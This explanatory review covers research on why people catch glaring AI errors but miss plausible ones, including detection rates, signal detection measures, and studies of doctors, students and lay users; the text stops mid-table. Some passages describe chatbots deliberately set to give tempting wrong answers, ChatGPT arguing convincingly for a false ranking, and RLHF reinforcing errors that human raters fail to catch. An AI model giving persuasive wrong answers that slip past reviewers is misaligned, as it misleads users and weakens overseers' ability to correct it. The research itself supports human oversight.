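# Why people notice glaring AI failures but miss plausible wrong answers

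## What separates a glaring AI error from a plausible one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether the reader notices it. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and AI safety study which mistakes people catch, how they treat a system afterward, and what developers learn from users' reactions. A common view among them is that people readily catch absurd mistakes but miss ones that look right.

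*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives "Add 3913 and 92" as an example of a simple request on which a model can fail even though it handles far longer sums. The right answer is 4005. If a model answered 105, a reader could reject it without adding anything, because the sum of two positive numbers must be larger than each of them. If it answered 3995, the reader would have to do the addition or use a calculator to find the error, because that number is about the right size and ends in the right digit. Although 3995 is closer to the right answer, either error would matter in a ledger that has to balance.

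The answer 105 is a *glaring error* because most of the intended users would notice it without checking anything outside the output. The answer 3995 is a *plausible error* because it looks like a correct answer, so noticing it takes knowledge or checking. The two differ in *error salience*, which is how readily a given person, with the time and means at hand, notices that an output is wrong. Salience is a matter of degree, and many real errors fall between these two examples.

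How glaring an error is also depends on the reader. If a program asks for the eleventh item in a list of ten, an error called an out-of-range index, a programmer may see it in a second. To someone who does not read code, the line looks like any other. A pretest in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) illustrates this with other errors, though it had only three readers, too few to measure the effect. One programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification without knowing that it contained planted errors. Only the programmer flagged an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database through an input field. All three objected in some way to an ethical problem, a surveillance feature with a buried opt-out.

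Whether readers notice an error also depends on their time, their patience and whether they can check the answer. Even an expert cannot compare a summary against a source document they don't have. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators score chatbot answers over three rounds. They reported that as the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. They conclude that the reader partly creates the error. Each round changed both the tasks and the scoring forms, so the study cannot separate the effect of denser material from that of a new form, but a tired reader is plausibly less likely to notice errors.

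### Grading errors without arguing in a circle

If "subtle" just means "the kind people miss", then "people miss subtle errors" is true by definition. Research on the question can easily become circular in this way. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of students' own accounts of AI mistakes, concludes that students spot obvious errors in familiar subjects and miss subtle ones that take expertise to detect. This may well be right, but students can describe only the errors they noticed, at the time or later, so their accounts are weak evidence about errors they never noticed.

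A much larger study, Potts and Sudhof's *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), has a related difficulty. They used an AI model to annotate 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations and classed 79% of the failures as invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. This includes cases where the user believed a false answer and cases where the user saw at once that it was false and closed the window. The figure is useful to anyone who monitors a chatbot through complaints, but it cannot show that the errors were hard to see.

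Researchers can avoid this problem by grading each error by a standard that does not depend on whether the study's participants caught it, such as expert or annotator judgement. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of AI answers written from supplied documents, annotators separated "evident" conflicts with the document, such as a misspelled name or a wrong number, from "subtle" ones, such as a substituted term that shifts the meaning. A weakness of this approach is that the collection omits any error that every annotator missed.

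Researchers can fix the size of an error before anyone looks at it by planting the error themselves. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed twelve experienced teachers an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, on a scale of 1 to 5, after moving some of the ratings by at least two points. They dropped planted errors that a viewer could not verify from the video alone, which left 26. This screening makes the grading less ambiguous, but it also removes errors that take outside knowledge to catch, which are the kind "plausible" is meant to describe. The result therefore probably makes the reviewers look better at catching errors than they are.

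Other studies grade errors by the difficulty of the task. Zhou and colleagues gave each question a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people they would expect to fail it. The score depends on the number of carries for sums and the number of letters for anagrams. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty by the complexity of the diagram that an AI tool had to draw.

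Difficulty is a convenient but imperfect measure of salience because it is a property of the question, not the answer. It can't distinguish between the answers 105 and 3995 to the same easy sum. A task can also be hard to do but easy to check. Few people would find "acknowledgements" in that sixteen-letter jumble, but anyone who has the word can compare it with the letters one by one.

Another approach is to ask people how reasonable a mistake is. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used real conversations from a parenting chatbot. When asked which brand of car seat to buy, the chatbot in one case explained where in the car to install the seat, and in another discussed brands of baby food. One group of parents estimated the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question that way, and parents also rated how useful each answer was. Dreyfuss and Raux kept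 five pairs in which both answers were about equally useless but differed sharply in reasonableness.

This grading is careful, but it measures how foolish a mistake looks rather than how easy it is to notice. A parent who wants a brand name can see that neither answer contains one, but might hold the more foolish answer against the chatbot more. The same goes for *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), where a "plausible" miss is a person beside the track whom a human would also struggle to see. Such studies can show how people penalise different kinds of errors, but they show much less about which errors people would have found on their own.

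### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a study has graded its errors well and reports that people caught 95% of them. That is the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that people identify as wrong. If people must accept or reject every output, the remaining 5% is the *false approval rate*, which some papers call the human false positive rate. A person who rejects everything catches 100% of the errors, so the detection rate means little unless we also know how many correct outputs the same person rejected.

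Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, puts the two together. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check AI-assisted work. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Person rejects the output | Person accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
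| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection (of the suspicion that it is wrong) |

The theory supposes that each output leaves the reader with some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for wrong outputs than for correct ones. The reader rejects whatever exceeds a personal cut-off, the *criterion*. If the impressions for wrong and for correct outputs form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their peaks measures how well the reader tells them apart:

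d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

Suppose a reader rejects 20% of correct answers, catches 95% of glaring errors and catches 60% of plausible ones. Since z(0.20) is about −0.84, the reader's d′ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5, for glaring errors and 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1, for plausible ones. A more suspicious reader might catch 95% of plausible errors but also reject 71% of correct answers. That reader's d′ for plausible errors is 1.64 − 0.55, again about 1.1. The suspicious reader catches far more plausible errors but is no better at telling them apart from correct answers.

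The first reader's two detection rates are directly comparable because that reader judged both kinds of error among the same correct answers, with a single false alarm rate. Detection rates from two separate studies lack this shared baseline. Peh and colleagues write that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion".

Checking tasks often contain only a handful of errors, and a reader who catches all of them has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90. Papers also differ in what they call a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, whereas other papers count catching an error as a hit. This doesn't change d′, but the "false alarm rate" in that paper is the rate at which people accepted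 wrong advice, measured only where the person and the AI had at first disagreed.

Peh and colleagues also give a formula for where a reader *should* set the criterion. The reader should reject an output once the impression it leaves is β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stake in sparing a correct output ÷ stake in catching a wrong one)

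Each stake is the benefit of judging correctly plus the harm of judging wrongly. When the stakes are equal, β should be 9 for a system that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. If catching an error matters ten times as much as accepting a correct answer, those thresholds fall to 0.9 and 9.9. A sensible reader therefore accepts more answers from a more accurate system and misses a larger share of its errors, so a low detection rate does not by itself prove carelessness.

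### Trust, reliance and feedback

This connects detection to an older idea from the study of autopilots and control rooms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and defines calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. In this field, *trust calibration* means how closely either trust or reliance follows the system's actual accuracy. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads people to reject a system that would have helped them. The paper adds that trust can be more or less specific. A person may judge a chatbot's overall accuracy correctly and still not know which of its answers to doubt.

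*Overreliance* means acting on an AI's output when it is wrong. People may do this because they miss the error, but they may also suspect an answer and use it anyway, so Dong and colleagues measured the two separately: whether the teachers agreed less with the planted ratings, and then whether they moved their own scores towards them. The opposite failure, *algorithm aversion*, is choosing a human over a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

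*User feedback* consists of the ratings, votes between two answers, and complaints that developers collect from ordinary users, along with behaviour such as rephrasing a question or leaving. It costs little to collect and reflects what people actually use the system for. But it only records reactions, and users have no reason to react to an error they haven't noticed.

Developers also train models on human approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve a wrong answer, this training can reinforce it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the risk for AI systems that do research, where systematic flaws in human supervision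 tend to produce systematic errors that later human review is unlikely to catch.

### The claim and its three links

*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, May 2026) expresses the common view that obvious hallucinations (false content that a model makes up) are "easy to catch" and that the real trouble comes from convincing falsehoods. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also runs technology at an AI company, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines". *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* suggests that progress in AI may remove obvious errors while producing ones that are harder to recognize, but its evidence is a single trial with ChatGPT, which the article itself calls too slight for firm conclusions. The Axios examples, which include invented quotations in a published book about AI and truth, are limited to errors that somebody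 eventually caught.

The claim combines three things that don't always happen together: noticing an error, penalising the system for it, and reporting it to the developer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides evidence on the link between the first two. Its participants read flawed chains of AI reasoning, and those who flagged the flaw reported much lower trust than those who missed it. But people who already trusted the system less may also have looked harder for flaws, so penalising the system may not explain the whole difference. People who notice an error and are bothered by it may still close the window without reporting it.

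Small differences in how often users notice and report errors can add up. Suppose a model makes 1,000 glaring errors and 1,000 plausible ones, and users notice 950 and 600 of them, as the invented reader above would. If they report one in ten of the glaring errors they notice, but only one in twenty of the plausible ones because those annoy them less, the developer receives 95 complaints about glaring errors and 30 about plausible ones. A developer who relied on these complaints would conclude that glaring errors were about three times as common, even though the model made equal numbers of each.

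## How often do people miss wrong answers from AI?

Measured miss rates range from about 8% to about 80%. The lowest rate comes from engineering students who knew the subject and only had to judge whether each solution was right. The highest come from inexperienced radiologists who were shown wrong suggestions, and from people solving trick questions with a chatbot that researchers had set to give the tempting wrong answer. Most studies planted errors without varying how obvious they were, so they can't show whether glaring errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. To test that, a study would have to show the same people both kinds of error in the same material.

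### Obvious and subtle errors side by side

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They used 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote three answers to each: a correct one, one with subtle fabrications and one with conspicuous fabrications. In one example, the right answer was "white". The subtle version changed this to a "pale violet hue", while the conspicuous version made it "a brilliant shade of neon green" and added a secret kept by space agencies.

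Each of the 419 participants, all adults living in the US, rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as catching an error. Participants caught 53% of the conspicuous fabrications and 29% of the subtle ones, and rated 72% of the correct answers as accurate. About half of the participants also saw a general warning that the answers might be inaccurate, modelled on ChatGPT's at the time. Those who saw no warning caught 48% of the conspicuous fabrications and 25% of the subtle ones.

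General suspicion cannot explain why people detected 53% of the conspicuous errors but only 29% of the plausible ones, because both detection rates share the same false alarm rate (how often people rated correct answers "inaccurate"). The paper doesn't give that rate, since the 28% of ratings that didn't mark correct answers as accurate include "unsure" as well as "inaccurate". But the difference in d′, a measure of how well people tell wrong answers from correct ones, doesn't depend on it. That difference is z(0.53) − z(0.29), or about 0.6, in favour of the conspicuous errors.

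How well people did in absolute terms is less certain. If all of those remaining ratings were rejections, participants would have rejected subtly wrong answers hardly more often than correct ones. The average ratings suggest they did somewhat better: 3.99 for correct answers, 3.21 for subtle fabrications and 2.43 for conspicuous ones.

Participants missed nearly half of the conspicuous fabrications, so many of these were not glaring errors. The conspicuous answers tended to contain larger fabrications and more alarming language, so we can't tell from the experiment which feature helped participants notice them. Two thirds of the answers were wrong, far more than chatbot users would normally see.

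*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 560 people and answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which are newer than GPT-3.5 but still date from before 2025. It reports average ratings instead of detection rates. Participants who saw only the answers gave correct ones 3.98 out of 5, subtle fabrications 3.66 and conspicuous ones 3.01. Subtle errors therefore lowered the average rating by only about a third of a point.

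Two other groups had Google results to check the answers against. One group saw the top three results beside each answer, and the other ran the searches themselves. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer. Ratings for subtle fabrications fell to about 3.4, still on the accurate side of the scale's midpoint, while ratings for conspicuous ones fell to about 2.6. The gap between the two was at least as wide as it was without search results. Participants were also less confident in their ratings of subtle fabrications than of conspicuous ones, so some may have had doubts that they didn't resolve.

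Psychologists found a similar pattern long before chatbots. Snoopy, from *Peanuts*, is a dog, but many people who hear a question about the comic strip in which "Snoopy is a black and white cat" don't notice the error. According to *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), Erickson and Mattson showed in 1981 that people are more likely to notice a wrong word when its meaning is further from the right one, so "mouse" is easier to catch than "cat". These errors are in questions rather than answers, but they avoid one weakness of the chatbot experiments. Only one word changes, so the more obvious version doesn't contain more errors.

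### Students and programmers

People sometimes catch nearly all of an AI's real mistakes. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 engineering students each judged four GPT-5.1 solutions to multiple-choice problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. Two solutions were correct and two were wrong, all with short rationales. The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgements (a false approval rate of 7.9%) and rejected correct ones in 16 of 76 (a false alarm rate of 21.1%). These rates give a d′ of about 2.2, which means the students could tell correct solutions from wrong ones quite well.

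GPT-5.1 made these errors without being prompted to, and it chose the same wrong option in most of its 100 attempts at each question. Otherwise the conditions favoured the students. All of them had taken or were taking a relevant course. In the survey, the researchers asked them directly whether each solution was correct, and a student could solve the problem and compare answers. Half of the solutions were wrong, so the students had reason to be somewhat suspicious. With only two wrong solutions, the result depends heavily on which two the researchers picked.

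Students who used AI more often tended to judge the solutions less accurately, with a rank correlation of −0.36. This may be because frequent users check less, or because weaker students use AI more.

An older study found a much higher miss rate for programming answers. As Deutsch and Oca recount, Kabir and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. More than half of the answers were wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional. Checking one multiple-choice answer in a familiar subject is probably easier than checking a programming answer, where the mistake may be anywhere in the code or the explanation. The lower miss rate for GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't show that people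 have become better at catching errors.

Students who use a chatbot as a tutor are worse placed to notice wrong answers, because they ask about things they have not yet learned. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied this in an online course. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, the team built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics, programmed some errors into its answers and examined how well learners could detect them. The team's follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), notes that learners using such chatbots often engage shallowly and fail to detect errors.

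Students seem more likely to miss a marking error when it is in their favour. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics courses, cites earlier research in which students found it harder to detect feedback that called a wrong answer correct. A student has an obvious reason to look again when a right answer loses marks, but not when a wrong answer earns full marks.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gives an example of an AI error that is easy to notice. If the AI faults a student for writing €0.30 where the solution has 30 cents, most students should soon see that they were right. The paper contrasts this with well-phrased but wrong explanations, which it predicts will give students false ideas without their noticing. The study analysed the AI's feedback but did not measure how many students noticed either kind of error.

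### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Professionals often meet AI output as a draft to approve. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a misspelled medication name
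- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and 90% agreed afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy.

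If the doctors missed every error at least 65% of the time and the average was about 67%, the rates for the four errors can't have differed much. Yet some should have been easier to notice than others. A misspelling is visible on the page, whereas to catch the blood clot a doctor has to think of a diagnosis that the draft doesn't mention. The similar rates count against a simple version of the claim that people readily catch obvious errors.

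There are at least two possible explanations. The study counted corrections, so a doctor who saw the misspelled drug name and judged it harmless would count as having missed it. The doctors may also have stopped reading closely because 14 of the 18 drafts were fine, and could then miss a misspelling as easily as a misdiagnosis. Biro and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, *automation complacency*, in which people check a system less because it has usually been right.

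Reviewers did better in another hospital study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed this from their notes, and the least experienced doctor left it in. The model made this error by itself, but one error is not enough to estimate how often doctors miss such errors.

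The audit also found six cases where the AI had left something out. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. In the discharge study, though, the doctors left out the same items in 58% of the notes they wrote by hand, and may have thought some of them unimportant. *For the record* also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so reviewers can catch most errors in some kinds of draft.

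In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 healthcare professionals at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. Of these regular users, 64% said they had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. They said they checked 70% of outputs line by line on average, and those who trusted AI more tended to check less.

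*Ambient AI in primary care* covers 141 British general practitioners who used AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Of these, 44% reported finding errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and about half considered the errors insignificant or minor. Although most found errors in only a minority of the notes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of them. Many of those edits presumably concerned style or completeness, so edits are a poor measure of how many errors doctors notice.

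Neither survey can show how often people miss errors, because both cover only the errors people noticed. The 36% of regular users in Romania who said they had never seen a serious error may have received fewer of them, or may have checked less carefully.

### Failing to see an error, and deferring anyway

Many experiments record only a person's final decision, which is the same whether the person missed the error or suspected it and deferred anyway.

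Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their 1,372 participants solved seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. The wrong answer is plausible, but anyone can check it in a few seconds.

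Most participants could consult GPT-4o while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, participants with access opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed wrong answers 79.8% of the time and overrode correct ones 7.3% of the time.

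The chatbot wasn't responsible for all of these mistakes, since people working alone also got many of the problems wrong. On the problems for which GPT-4o would give a wrong answer, participants with access to the chatbot got 31.5% right, compared with 45.8% for people without it. The wrong advice therefore lowered scores by about 14 percentage points, averaged over all these problems, including those on which people didn't ask for it.

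In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer, and the ratings were about the same whether GPT-4o was set to be right or wrong. People who knowingly went along with doubtful answers should have been less confident in them, so most participants probably had not noticed anything wrong.

Shaw and Nave also offered some participants money for each correct answer and told them after each problem whether they were right. This group overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also overrode fewer correct answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier (d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group). Apparently, many people in the control group could have found the errors but didn't look for them. The experiment can't separate the effect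 of the money from the effect of the feedback, and even with both, participants followed 58% of the wrong answers.

A trial with doctors leaves the same question open. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In mid-2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each one. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for half of the doctors and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

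Doctors who got unmodified advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Doctors who got flawed advice on three of the six cases did so in 76.1% of cases overall. On the main score, which also graded the doctors' reasoning and proposed next steps, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

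That 62% doesn't measure how often doctors detected the planted errors. Using ChatGPT was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors may have been right without ever seeing the error. Others may have made unrelated mistakes, since doctors given unmodified advice were also wrong in nearly 10% of cases. The trial does show that flawed advice made doctors' diagnoses worse, even after training intended to prevent this.

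A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Its 72 AI-trained doctors received recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases, and a random half also saw cues about how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. The doctors who saw cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the doctors without cues made mistakes they could have avoided. Because every doctor received flawed advice, the trial can't show whether the newer model's errors did more or less damage than those in the earlier trial.

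### How much expertise helps

The clearest comparison of experience levels comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

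When the suggestions were right, the two groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would learn very little about who could catch an error. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced readers did much better, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time. These figures don't include readings made without suggestions, so the drop in accuracy from good to bad suggestions combines the help from the good ones with the harm from the bad ones. Sánchez treats single studies and simulated reading experiments of this kind as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence.

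*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than their seniors do. Experts also deferred to machines well before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

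Comparisons between experts and lay people are much weaker, because none of these experiments gave both groups the same errors. The lay participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment missed 71% of the subtle fabrications, and the primary care doctors left two thirds of their planted errors uncorrected. These rates don't show whether doctors are much better than the public at spotting medical errors, because the lay people rated general-knowledge answers for accuracy, while the doctors worked through a batch of messages.

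Motivation to think does not make up for a lack of knowledge either. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment with search results, participants who enjoyed analytical thinking rated obvious fabrications lower than other participants did, but they were no better at recognising subtle ones. They were also more confident in their ratings throughout.

### Why an average would mislead

The table gives the rates that these studies allow, rounded to whole percentages. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

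| Study and condition | Participants | Share of outputs wrong | What counts as a miss | Miss rate | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, conspicuous errors | 419 lay adults | 67% | Not rating the answer inaccurate | 47% | At most 28% |
| Nahar and colleagues, subtle errors | The same adults | 67% | Not rating the answer inaccurate | 71% | At most 28% |
| Kabir and colleagues | People judging programming answers | — | Not detecting the error | Nearly 40% | — |
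| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | 22% | Not correcting the draft | 67% | — |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | Radiologists | 30% | Rating the mammogram wrongly | 80% | 20% rated wrongly |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | Radiologists | 30% | Rating the mammogram wrongly | 55% | 18% rated wrongly |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 238 people with a chatbot | About half | Following the answer after consulting | 80% | 7% |
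| Shaw and Nave, money and feedback | 238 people with a chatbot | About half | Following the answer after consulting | 58% | 8% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | 50% | Accepting the solution | 8% | 21% |

The plain average of the nine miss rates is about 56%, but it doesn't estimate anything useful. Some counted misses may not be failures to notice an AI error, since a doctor who leaves a misspelling alone may have seen it, and a radiologist can rate a mammogram wrongly without following the AI's suggestion. The models also range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Most importantly, the researchers chose which errors to show, so adding a study with harder-to-spot errors would raise the average. Weighting the studies by size wouldn't help, because it would mostly favour the large online experiments with lay people.

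Differences within a study are better suited to averaging, because the people, the task and the definition of a miss stay the same. Several experiments that each compared obvious with subtle errors could give a useful average gap, even if their overall miss rates varied widely. So far, only the GPT-3.5 experiment provides detection rates for that comparison, 53% for obvious errors and 29% for subtle ones. The follow-up with newer models supports the direction of that gap.

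To estimate how often users of a particular chatbot miss its errors, researchers would need to take a random sample of the wrong answers it actually gives, mix them with correct ones in the usual proportion, and show them all to its usual users while they worked on their own tasks. None of the studies in the table did this. The engineering students, for example, judged real errors from GPT-5.1, but they saw only two, and they knew their job was to say whether each solution was correct.

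## What makes a wrong answer hard to notice?

Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees from 1996 to 2007. His 2,326 career wins put him fifth among managers in Major League Baseball. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked ChatGPT to argue for the false claim that he ranks third. ChatGPT cited "the evidence from Wikipedia", gave the right dates and number of wins, and put Torre third. Some participants believed this, even though they could also read ChatGPT's argument against the claim, which placed him fifth.

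The ranking is the only thing wrong with the answer, and the usual warning signs are missing:

| Cause | Warning sign it removes | In the Torre answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polished form | Hesitant or clumsy wording | It opens with a flat "Yes" |
| An explanation | A bare assertion that invites doubt | Dates, a total and a mention of Wikipedia surround the ranking |
| The kind of flaw | A conflict within the answer | Nothing else in it contradicts "third" |
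| Missing knowledge | A conflict with what the reader knows | Few people know the order of the top managers |
| The cost of checking | A conflict with an outside source | The reader would have to find a list of managers by wins |

Researchers have tested some of these causes in controlled experiments. For fluency and knowledge, the evidence is mostly observational.

### Confident wording, length and citations

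In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had language models explain the same answers in different ways, then asked 179 people how likely each answer was to be right. Each explanation began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in one of three lengths. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, depending on the model. The briefest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

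Participants trusted answers more when they were worded confidently or came with longer explanations. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest versions, compared with 50% for guessing.

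In a companion experiment, people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% or 60% on the same measure, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 75% and 78%. The models therefore had information that could have warned readers, but their ordinary explanations didn't convey it. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So it is reasonable to pay attention to confident wording, but doing so misleads people when the wording has little to do with accuracy.

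The effect of length is harder to interpret because the longer explanations also contained more reasons and details, and participants may have responded to those rather than to the number of words. The effect of hedging is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since the hedged explanations often gave reasons for doubt as well as expressing it.

*Critical or Compliant?* better isolates the effect of confident wording. Participants read step-by-step explanations of an AI's moral judgements, in versions that differed only in words expressing how certain a claim is, such as "might" or "definitely". The average difference in length was 1.5 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the wording was hedged, 50.4% of participants reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Ratings of trust hardly changed.

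These percentages seem to include explanations with no planted error, because they average 46%, well below the 58% average for the flawed ones. Confident wording may therefore have made people less suspicious of all explanations without making them worse at telling flawed ones from sound ones.

Citations also make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are worthless. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults and randomly added reference links to some answers. The links raised trust, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones did.

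In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were random pages from searches on other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones but, the researchers report, still more than answers with none.

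Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. When they checked, they trusted answers with random citations no more than answers without citations. People who checked also trusted the answers less, but checking may have lowered their trust, or doubt may have led them to check.

Both citation experiments measured trust, not whether people noticed errors. People who trust an answer more are presumably less likely to catch a mistake in it, but neither experiment included planted mistakes to test this.

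The evidence on fluency is weaker still. The three evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study tended to reward long, dense answers and long lists of references, often regardless of the references' quality. In one task, the user wanted to see the cherry blossom in Japan but could travel only in mid-May. The chatbot LeChat suggested three blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would have gone. The evaluators rarely objected to misplaced material of this kind. But all three evaluators belonged to the research team, and the study didn't compare answers that had the same content but differed in fluency, so it can't show that fluency by itself hides errors.

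### Explanations help when they are right and hurt when they are wrong

An explanation might help readers notice a wrong answer by giving them something to examine. Si and colleagues tested this with 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16. Each person judged whether 20 claims were true. Half were, and all came from a collection that people had written to fool one another. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw, respectively, Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim.

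ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table splits each group's accuracy by whether that explanation was right, even for groups that never saw it. A dash means no comparable time is available.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | — |
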